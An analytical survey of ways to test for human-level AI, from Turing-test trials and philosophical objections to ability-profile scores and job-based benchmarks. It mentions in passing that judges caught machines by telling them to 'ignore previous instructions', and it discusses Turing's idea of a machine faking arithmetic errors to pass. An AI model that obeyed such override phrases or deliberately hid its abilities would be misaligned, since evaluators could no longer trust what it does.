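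In Turing's sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The player pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing later explains that a machine built for the game would make such mistakes on purpose, since perfect arithmetic would give it away. To win, a machine needs both broad ability and a good imitation of human limits. Critics have argued ever since about which of the two passing the test measures.

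In *Can Machines Think?*, a 1985 essay, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2004) argued that the test is more than hard enough, provided that the interrogator uses the freedom to ask about anything. One of his examples was CYRUS, a program that answered questions as if it were Cyrus Vance, a former US secretary of state. It did well on questions about Vance's meetings and travels. But when Dennett asked whether he had ever met a female head of state, to see if the program knew that Indira Gandhi and Margaret Thatcher were women, it could answer neither yes nor no. An interrogator who asked only about diplomatic trips would have missed this gap. Dennett worried that people would run easier versions of the test and draw conclusions that only the full version supports.

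### Trials with ordinary judges

For decades, no program came close to passing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, a few unsubtle lines of questioning were enough to expose the programs that entered the annual Loebner Prize contest in the 1990s. In 2025, Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* reported the first trials in which judges who talked with a machine and a person at the same time could not tell which was which. Jones and Bergen published a fuller account with an additional trial in May 2026, as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*.

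Each judge used a split screen to chat with a person and an AI system for up to five minutes, then said which one was the person. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They took turns as judges and as the human witnesses, and the researchers did not select them for expertise. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

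Jones and Bergen gave the models one of two prompts. The short one told the model it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human, and added background such as the rules and recent news. The "persona" prompt also told it to act like an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture and uses slang. To check that the judges could spot an obvious machine, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. The table gives the share of games in which judges picked the AI system as the human.

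| System | Students | Prolific | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, short prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A judge who guesses will pick the machine as the human half the time, so a score near 50% means judges cannot tell the two apart. With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 scored significantly above 50% in both groups. Judges chose it almost three times as often as they chose the real person. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues have since cited this result to argue that human-level AI already exists.

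Jones and Bergen's trial is probably harder for the machine than Turing's game in one respect. Turing compared the machine with a man pretending to be a woman, and such a man would presumably win less than half the time against a woman telling the truth. Jones and Bergen required a win rate of about 50%.

Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that this was a forecast, not the pass mark. It would make a poor pass mark. Judges correctly picked the person over GPT-4.5 with the short prompt 64% of the time and over ELIZA 77% of the time, so GPT-4.5 would pass and ELIZA would miss by only seven points.

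The trial's main weakness is that judges mostly didn't ask the probing questions Dennett wanted. The rules let them ask anything, as he also wanted, but they made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Judges who said something bizarre, or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, were right most often.

In a 1952 radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, Turing proposed a jury of people who were not experts on machines, which would judge many times. He said it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred, compared with the fifty years in his earlier forecast about five-minute conversations. He evidently expected serious questioning to be much harder for a machine to pass than a short chat.

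Language models have so far passed longer trials too. For the 2026 paper, 205 new Prolific participants played fifteen-minute games, and both language models passed. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had withdrawn it, won 59% of its games, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. All three figures are lower than those for Prolific judges in the five-minute games. Llama, the only language model in both trials, fell from 65% to 56%. With this many games, a drop of that size could be chance, but it could also be because more time helps the judge.

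Jones and Bergen leave expert judges and tests of an hour or more to future work. A bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor specifies two-hour interviews, which would be one such test. The expertise that matters may not be knowledge of AI, since judges in the existing trials who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were not consistently more accurate.

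Wellyanto and colleagues gave judges another advantage by recruiting 20 friends and colleagues of the person being imitated. Their system imitated one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that author's messages. In rounds of up to ten minutes, judges chose the real author over the system 13 times out of 20. In ten other rounds, the system competed against a friend who was also impersonating the author, and judges chose the system seven times. This second comparison resembles Turing's between a machine impostor and a human one, but the samples are too small to support firm conclusions. Thirteen out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 43% to 82%. Each round had a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, to stop judges from asking personal questions that would have made the game trivial.

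Speech is harder to imitate than typed conversation. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,968 judgements of conversations involving nine speech systems and 28 people, and none of the systems passed. Turing intended typing to hide timing and tone of voice, so failing a spoken test counts against a system's humanlikeness more than its intellect.

### A machine with every answer stored

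The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that a machine could pass the test with no intelligence at all. Two people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Suppose programmers wrote out and stored every sensible one. Whenever the judge typed a message, the machine would find a stored conversation that began with exactly the words exchanged so far and send the next line. Its replies would be as good as those its programmers wrote, but Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster. If he is right, intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers, and conversation alone cannot show that a system is intelligent.

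In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible but denies that it could exist in our universe. He treats the test as an interactive proof, a procedure from computer science in which a questioner becomes convinced of a claim through repeated, unpredictable challenges, with a small and known chance of error. Suppose someone claims they can tell two brands of cola apart by taste. A person who is only guessing will get 20 blind tastings right about once in a million attempts, so 20 correct answers are strong evidence that the person can tell the colas apart and would also have succeeded in other tastings. In the same way, a machine that handles a long run of unpredictable questions could very probably have handled others.

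The machine probably could not get this general ability by storing an answer to everything, because there are too many things a judge could type. By a classic estimate, ordinary English carries about one bit of information per character, so the number of plausible texts doubles with each character. After the judge has typed 400 characters, or about 70 words, there are roughly 2^400 plausible inputs. That is more than 10^120, one physicist's estimate of the number of bits the observable universe could hold. Jones and Bergen allowed 300 characters per message, so a judge could reach 400 characters in two messages.

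The same calculation applies to Llama 3.1 405B, whose 405 billion parameters hold about 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits each. Even with only one bit per input, a lookup table of that size could not cover every possible 43-character input from the judge, so Llama did not pass by looking up whole conversations.

Shieber's answer works against Block's machine, but it requires the examiner to know roughly how much the machine can store, so the verdict no longer rests on conversation alone. The calculation also assumes that the judge might type anything. If most judges ask about the witness's job and how the day is going, a much smaller stock of replies will cover most of what they say. ELIZA works from a short script and still won 23% of its games. Shieber's argument therefore depends on a skilled interrogator as much as Dennett's does.

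### Human quirks and human style

Robert French, a cognitive scientist, objected in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that the test detects only human intelligence, not intelligence in general. He imagined islanders who know no flying animals except seagulls and decide that something flies only if they cannot tell it from a seagull, a test that aeroplanes and bats would fail. French thought a clever judge could catch any machine that had not lived a human life. The judge would first ask a group of people to rate, for example, how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, then ask the human and the machine the same questions and see whose ratings were closer to the group's average. People's answers depend on thousands of associations that they never consciously learned, and a machine without them would fail however well it reasoned.

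Turing had already accepted that a machine might think quite unlike a person and fail the game for that reason. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) explains that he meant the game only as a sufficient condition for intelligence, so failing it does not show that a machine lacks intelligence. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 36% of the time with the short prompt and 73% of the time with the persona. The persona's few lines about slang and shyness could not have given the model intelligence it lacked, so the lower score was not proof that it lacked intelligence.

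French's prediction about machines that have not lived a human life looks weaker now than it did in 1990. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text written by people who have lived one, and Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experience were among the least effective at exposing the models. But few if any judges used French's method of comparing ratings with a survey, so it may still work.

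Some researchers would rather stop comparing AI with people altogether. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes a *Science* article that argues against judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a human.

A pass may also reflect style more than ability. The reasons judges gave most often were linguistic style, such as a typing error, and how smoothly the conversation went. Jones and Bergen reply that the machine in a three-party test has to seem more human than a real person, and cannot do so by superficial tricks alone. This is only partly convincing, because if judges decide by style, the player with the more convincing style wins, and the human witnesses had no coaching. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well as the model if they too had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

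In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" and that the models won by making humanlike mistakes. He doubts that Turing had such traits in mind, though the wrong sum in Turing's sample dialogue suggests that Turing expected some humanlike mistakes. The results support Bergen's reading. Passing the test with untrained judges is good evidence that a system can stand in for a stranger in a short chat, but much weaker evidence that it matches people at the range of tasks Turing hoped the questions would cover. Training judges by giving them feedback after each game and paying them for correct answers would make a pass more informative.

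### Days of work instead of an interview

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposes the Turing-AGI Test. As in Turing's test, the judge is free to choose what to test, but the machine does not have to pass as human. The test subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and software such as a web browser and Zoom. The judge designs several days of work without revealing it in advance. In Ng's example, the subject trains as a call-centre operator, then takes calls and receives feedback. The system passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human.

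Because the judge assesses the work, a system no longer loses by answering too quickly or knowing too much, and it gains nothing by faking typing errors. Ng says that simulating such errors helped programs fool judges in the Loebner Prize. He also prefers an unannounced assignment to a fixed benchmark, because developers tune their models to published test sets, at least indirectly. The training period also tests whether the system can learn an unfamiliar job from instruction and practice, which a short conversation mostly leaves out.

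Ng expects failures on his test to be useful because he thinks companies claim to be close to AGI by lowering the standard for it. He has seen these claims put students off whole fields of study and lead chief executives to plan around abilities that AI is unlikely to have within a year or two. He argues that most people would expect a real AGI to pass the test, so a competition that every system failed would correct their expectations and make an investment bubble, and a resulting collapse in AI funding, less likely.

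Failing Ng's test is supposed to count against a system, as failure does in ARC Prize's argument though not in Turing's. But Ng's standard is a skilled professional, and many adults would fail at a job they had only just learned. A system that did no better than those adults would fall short of Ng's standard without being worse than a typical person.

A system could also pass Ng's test by doing one job well, even though he defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. He does not say how many assignments a judge should set or how to choose them. Even to support the weaker claim that it can do nine-tenths of the jobs on some agreed list, a system would have to pass 29 assignments in a row. At three days each, these would take 87 days, and each would also need a skilled person for comparison.

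## The case for measuring each human cognitive ability

Testing a system on three days of call-centre work shows little about whether it could also keep accounts or teach a class. Psychologists have the same problem with people, whom they can't watch attempt every task. They instead test abilities that many tasks draw on, such as reasoning and memory, and infer how a person would do on other tasks. Some AI researchers want to test machines the same way. They argue that human intelligence has a known structure, so examiners can test each part separately and compare the system with people. On this view, a system is human-level if it matches people on every part, and the results show where any other system falls short. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a score.

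### The structure that psychologists found in people

Psychologists infer the structure of human cognitive abilities from correlations between tests. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. He proposed that all the tests drew on a single general ability, which he called g. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews a century of later work that found this pattern across tests, populations and cultures. One common factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores, and the general factors from independently built sets of tests correlated at above 0.95.

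Some tests correlate more closely than others. A person's vocabulary score predicts their score on a general-knowledge quiz better than it predicts how well they can picture a rotated shape. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding groups of closely correlated tests. In 1993, John Carroll surveyed the studies that had used it and arranged their results in three layers, building on earlier work by Raymond Cattell. The top layer is g. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned). The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as working out a rule from examples. The modern form of this scheme is Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which almost all major IQ tests now follow.

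Psychologists still disagree about why the tests correlate. Spearman thought g was a real mental resource. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test draws on many small processes, and that scores correlate because different tests share some of them. Others think that developing one ability in childhood helps develop others. The dispute hardly matters when testing a person, since the correlations support the same predictions whichever explanation is right. It matters more when testing a machine, because if the correlations come from how human brains develop, there is no particular reason to expect them in a system that developed differently.

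### Ten abilities at ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues count an AI system as an AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of one well-educated adult, not all such adults combined. They leave out specialised job knowledge, and also physical skill, because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. Their co-authors include Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists who developed CHC.

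"A Definition of AGI" takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of intelligence and gives each ten points out of 100. It then splits each ability into narrower ones and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. To test adaptation, for example, it uses the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the subject must infer a hidden rule for sorting cards from being told only "right" or "wrong". To test memory storage, a tester might ask the system to repeat an address it was given earlier in the day. To check whether a system invents facts, a tester might ask how Napoleon won a South African campaign that never took place.

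The definition describes each task and gives examples, but it doesn't include a fixed set of questions. Testers judge for themselves whether a system can do each task, using the best tests available at the time. Doing well on an existing dataset usually counts as necessary but not sufficient. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise testers to rephrase questions in case the system trained on the originals. Without a fixed set of questions, the definition is harder to game than a published benchmark and slower to go out of date, but two testers can give the same model different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a tester's judgements are reasonable.

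| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture (1 of 2) |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | – |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | – |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Finding rules (2 of 4), adaptation (0 of 1) |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sound (0 of 2), vision (1 of 4), combining the two (1 of 2) |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
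| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Fluency (4 of 6), avoiding invented facts (0 of 4) |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Perception (2 of 4), generating images (2 of 3), reasoning (0 of 2), scanning (0 of 1) |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Voice (2 of 3), speech sounds, rhythm and music (0 of 1 each) |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Seven of ten tests |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from images and sound, which GPT-4 as tested couldn't handle at all, and another 17 came from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing. GPT-5 gained nothing in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed.

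GPT-5's total of 57% shows how much of the list it could do, not how far it was behind a typical educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% stands for a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list. A lawyer who has forgotten her calculus and can't keep a beat would score lower, but how much lower is unknown because nobody gave the tests to a sample of adults.

The score is also for a model from August 2025. A year later, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models may score above zero on some of the abilities where GPT-5 did not. But in early 2026, language models could still only guess on mental-rotation tasks that researchers had given to schoolchildren, a kind of visual reasoning on which GPT-5 scored zero.

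Hendrycks and colleagues think current systems look more general than they are, because a strength in one ability can compensate for a weakness in another. A model that can't store new memories can still work on a long project if its software keeps supplying the history as text. A model that misremembers facts can search for them. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and expect the first to fail on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. By this standard, GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 relied partly on a contortion, because the harness condensed the model's earlier reasoning and returned it to the model.

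Krakauer takes nearly the opposite view of tools. He compares testing a tool-using model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write anything down. He has a point, since an appointment in a diary is as good as one remembered if its owner checks the diary. But notes preserve only what someone can put into words and find again, and much of what people gain from a month's practice can't be recorded that way. A fair test of memory storage would check whether a system still does a task better weeks after practising it, regardless of where it stores what it learned.

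### Turning ten scores into one

Very different systems can have the same total score across the ten abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, which would severely limit it. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) instead tries to correct the problem by changing how the total is calculated.

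The arithmetic mean can hide a weakness because it lets a high score make up for a low one. A system that scores 100% on one ability and 0% on another has a mean of 50%, the same as a system that scores 50% on both. The geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root, gives the first system 0% and the second 50%.

The arithmetic mean of GPT-5's scores is 57%, but the geometric mean is zero, because a single zero makes the product zero. GPT-4 has four zeros, so its geometric mean is also zero. A measure meant to penalize imbalance therefore can't distinguish two models whose arithmetic means are 30 points apart.

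Fourati's answer is to use a family of means that runs from lenient to strict. For scores s₁ to sₙ and an exponent p,

M_p = [ (s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n ]^(1/p)

At p = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. As p falls without limit, M_p approaches the lowest of the n scores, which amounts to the every-task reading applied to abilities. Instead of choosing one value of p, Fourati averages over the range from −1 to 1:

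AUC = ½ ∫ M_p dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The results below use the first version of the definition, which gave GPT-5 58%.

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| AUC | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, but it comes out at 16% because Fourati replaces every zero score with one millionth of full marks so that the formula still works. The result depends heavily on the replacement value, and would be about 31% with one thousandth and about 8% with one billionth. The AUC is much less sensitive, and would fall by only one or two points if Fourati left the zeros in place.

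However, the AUC still depends heavily on whether an ability scores exactly zero. Fourati simulates a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise the same. On the current profile, this change raises the arithmetic mean from 57% to 60% and the AUC from about 23% to 54%. A little memory may be worth that much, but the testers award whole points by judgement, so more than half of the successor's AUC depends on how they judged one ability.

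The score also depends on how the abilities are divided. Suppose we treat memory storage and memory retrieval as one ability, as Google DeepMind's framework does by putting both under memory. GPT-5 then has 4 points out of 20 for memory, or 20%, and no zeros. Its arithmetic mean over the resulting nine abilities is 61%, and its geometric mean rises from zero to 54%, although GPT-5 itself hasn't changed. An average has the same weakness as the share of tasks passed, which changed when we split one clock-reading task into five, but the geometric mean is affected far more.

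Fourati also argues that the AUC agrees better with independent tests. GPT-5's 24% is close to the 18% and 10% that two versions of it scored on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a different reasoning benchmark. This is weak support because the percentages are on unrelated scales, so there is no reason they should match, and because Fourati uses a different benchmark for each model.

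The right formula depends on how far one ability can make up for another, which varies with the task. Forgetting the previous day's work matters little for a system that translates single letters, but a lot for one that manages a building site for a year. No single value of p is right for both, and averaging over a range of values doesn't solve the problem. Publishing the profile, as advised, is better than reporting any of these totals.

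### Comparing a system with a spread of people

The framework that Burnell and colleagues published at Google DeepMind in March 2026 has no total. It also starts from a different list. Eight of its ten faculties are basic ones:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
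- executive functions, such as planning and switching between approaches

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

The list draws on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as psychological testing, and it differs from the CHC list in ways that would change a system's profile. In this list, general knowledge is only one part of memory, and reading is one part of perception. In *A Definition of AGI*, knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics are three of the ten abilities and account for 29 of GPT-5's 57 points. Speed is another of the ten, whereas Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware. They don't claim their list is definitive. But if experts can divide the human mind in such different ways, its structure is less settled than the case for this approach suggests.

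In their procedure, testers first give the system several tasks for each faculty, varied in format and difficulty. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of adults. Finally, for each faculty, they calculate the percentage of those adults the system outperforms. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, each with an estimate of its uncertainty.

A percentile shows how a system's score compares with the scores of people who took the same test, which a raw score alone does not. Suppose a system scores 70 out of 100 on two tests. If adults score between 50 and 65 on the first test and nearly all score above 90 on the second, the system beats every adult on the first and does worse than almost all of them on the second. Testing a range of people also makes it unnecessary to choose a single pass mark in advance, because readers can see whether the system would beat half the sample or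 nearly all of it.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the median on any faculty has significant weaknesses, and that one above the median on all ten matches at least half of the sample. Few people would be above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. If each pair correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, about one in eleven would be. So a system just above the median on every faculty would have a more balanced profile than most people do.

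The procedure is still only a plan. Burnell and colleagues have published profiles only for hypothetical systems, and they say good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Many of the existing good tests are public, so models may have trained on them.

The idea of grading AI by percentiles comes from an earlier DeepMind paper, *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which proposed a scale called Levels of AGI. An "Emerging" AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Skilled adults are those who have the relevant skill, so an AI's English writing is compared only with that of people fluent in English.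 In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals Emerging overall, although they were already Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays.

A system earns a level by reaching the percentile set for that level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues didn't define "most", but guessed that it would be a very high share and probably not all, because people aren't consistent across all tasks either. They also wanted testers to keep adding new tasks. Burnell's group, which includes several of the same researchers, is stricter, saying that a system behind people on even one of the ten faculties clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. In three years, DeepMind has moved from requiring most tasks to something close to requiring all of them, though the requirement now applies to faculties instead of tasks.

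### Whether the human factors exist in machines

Morris and colleagues also warned that tests from human psychology might not be valid for computers. For example, testing how many digits someone can repeat is useful because people who do well on it also tend to do well on other tasks that involve holding things in mind. A language model can repeat a long string of digits because the string is still in its input, so doing well may not mean that it can keep track of anything else.

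GPT-5 got full marks for working memory with text and none for working memory with sound. It also got full marks for transcribing speech but none for handling speech sounds, which includes judging whether two made-up words rhyme. A person who could transcribe a lecture but couldn't hear a rhyme would be very unusual. CHC puts the skills in each pair under one heading because they go together in people, but GPT-5 showed only one of the two.

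Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, looked for a general factor in machines by treating AI models as the test-takers. He collected the published scores of 39 language models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to models from December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Most models had no score on most of the benchmarks, so he had scores for only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs. He then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If one such sum captures nearly all the variation, the models differ mainly along a single scale from worse to better.

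AI models that scored well on one benchmark tended to score well on others. Across the eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive, and they averaged 0.82. For the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks (general knowledge, school maths, competition maths, coding and graduate-level science), the first component captured 90% of the variation in scores, compared with the 40% to 60% typical of people.

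Much of that came from differences in the models' release dates. Later models are better at everything because companies build them to be, so scores across a set of old and new models will correlate strongly whatever goes on inside them. Krakauer corrected for this by comparing each score with the trend for the model's release date. All the correlations remained positive, and the first component still captured 77% of the variance. A model that was good for its date at one kind of test tended to be good for its date at the others. He reports that Ilić and Gignac had found a similar figure, 66%, among 591 models. They took the factor as evidence of achievement, closer to crystallised knowledge than to fluid reasoning.

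The evidence for the "fall" in Krakauer's title is weaker. The first component captured 92% of the variation on the five benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released over the following six months. He thinks that companies at first all relied on larger models and more data, and then began to specialise. But each group had only seven models, and a few unusual ones could produce a drop of that size. He had only four models from the period after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Their scores suggest a second factor that separates deep search from broad recall, but he says that four models are too few to confirm it.

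Krakauer also reports that once he removed the general factor, 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks were negative, which he takes as a sign of hidden trade-offs, such as knowledge against coding. The negative signs alone are not evidence of specialisation, because removing the general factor tends to produce them anyway. The five benchmarks have almost equal weight in that factor, so removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to about zero. If one remainder is high, the others must be low on average. The correlations between remainders should therefore average about −0.25 even if the models make no trade-offs, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. His data may still show which benchmarks group together.

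Even the well-supported part of his result doesn't show that machines have the abilities in the CHC list. His core benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, science and code, mostly the areas where GPT-5 was already strong. None tests long-term memory storage, hearing or vision. Factor analysis would also miss an ability that every model lacks, because it works on differences between test-takers. If all 39 models scored zero on memory storage, those scores wouldn't vary, and the general factor would look just as strong as if memory storage had never been tested. A large general factor shows that models rank in much the same order on different tests, but it can't show that any of them performs as well as people.

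These problems matter little when the goal is to show that a system is not human-level. If most educated adults can remember an address from this morning and a system can't, the system falls short on that task, whether or not "memory storage" is a real unit inside it. Testers can use the list of human abilities as a checklist, which includes abilities that AI benchmarks neglect.

Certification is harder because it relies on inferring many abilities from a few tests. A psychologist can give a person an IQ test for an hour or two and predict how they will do at many other things, because the correlations between abilities are known for people. For a machine, testers would need to check every narrow ability directly and in several formats. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to find out how the faculties relate to real-world performance. One way would be to give a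 few dozen systems with different profiles the same unfamiliar jobs and see whether the profiles predict which jobs each system fails.

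## The case for testing whether a system can do people's jobs

If we test a system on the jobs themselves, we don't have to predict from a profile of its abilities whether it can do them. Nils Nilsson, an early leader in AI research, proposed this in 2005 as a replacement for the Turing test. Under his "employment test", quoted in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, AI programs have to "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and the fraction of these jobs they can do measures progress towards human-level AI. In lecture slides comparing the two tests, Nilsson listed sample jobs, including receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner.

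That fraction could rise without anyone building a human-level system if engineers wrote a separate program for each job, since none of the programs could take on a new one. Nilsson argued against this approach in a passage reproduced in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, calling for "general-purpose, educable systems" that can learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. Adams and colleagues point out that Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, had the same limitation as Deep Blue, since programmers would have to rebuild much of it before it could do insurance or call-centre work. Building one system that people can teach makes more sense than writing programs for thousands of separate jobs.

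OpenAI's charter sets the standard at "most economically valuable work". Like Nilsson's test, this is based on the share of paid work a system can do, but it doesn't require the system to learn, so a large enough collection of special-purpose programs might qualify. The charter also sets a higher bar than Nilsson's test in each job, because a system has to outperform people rather than just do the work acceptably.

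Another problem with counting work by its economic value is that the value changes once machines can do the work. Tractors and harvesters now do most of what farm labourers did for pay in 1800, and nobody thinks they are generally intelligent. As machines make a task cheap, it becomes a smaller part of the economy, and people move to work the machines can't do. Anyone applying the charter's definition has to say which year's economy they are using to weight the work.

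### Making coffee and getting a degree

Two informal tests from the AGI literature focus on abilities that Nilsson's test assumes. In 2007, Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, predicted that no robot would ever make coffee in a house it had not seen before. This task mainly tests physical competence, since the robot has to find the coffee and work an unfamiliar machine. Ben Goertzel's "robot college student test", from 2012, tests learning. The robot has to enrol at a university, take classes as human students do and get a degree.

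*What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ranks the coffee test as the easiest of the three, the degree as probably harder and employment as harder still. AI systems may not find the tests hard in that order. GPT-6 Astra has completed about 50 freelance projects to a professional standard but failed in all five attempts to lift a pot onto a pad. Claude Fable 5.2 may be better at physical tasks. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's claim that the model outperformed other frontier models on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a two-armed robot. But that robot is simulated, and it doesn't have to search an unfamiliar kitchen.

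Goertzel's test has become harder to interpret since he proposed it. A language model may have been trained on the textbooks, in which case it could pass the exams without learning anything in class. To measure what the model learned from the course, the university would have to examine it before the course as well as after.

### Work that professionals judge

A test of paid work needs less theory than a test of cognitive abilities. Testers can establish that a system can prepare a company's accounts without first showing that it has human-like working memory. Two benchmarks test computer work in this way.

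The first, OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, these are the occupations with the highest total pay among those that consist mostly of computer work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each with an example of the finished work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote from a price spreadsheet and make sure it meets World Health Organization standards.

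To score a model, other professionals from the same occupation compare its work with the human example, without being told which is which, and pick the better one or call a tie. They do this for the 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average, and two graders agree 71% of the time.

At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI. Graders preferred the model's work in 60% of comparisons, preferred the professional's in 26%, and called the other 14% ties. A model exactly as good as the professionals would win as often as it lost, so GPT-5.2 Pro was well past that point on these tasks.

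Graders may have rewarded appearance as well as substance. Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly but scored lower overall. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its layouts and files before submitting, its win rate rose by five percentage points. A client might care about layout too, but preferring the tidier of two reports doesn't show that both are fit to use.

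Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs its own version of GDPval and ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first in June 2026. In this version, an AI judge compares models with each other, so the ranking doesn't show how any of them compares with a professional.

### Work that a client would accept

Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the second benchmark, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from 240 projects that people had already completed. They bought most of them from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote work. The work includes product animations, floor plans, music arrangements and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

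The AI system gets the client's brief and files. Trained evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. Evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time.

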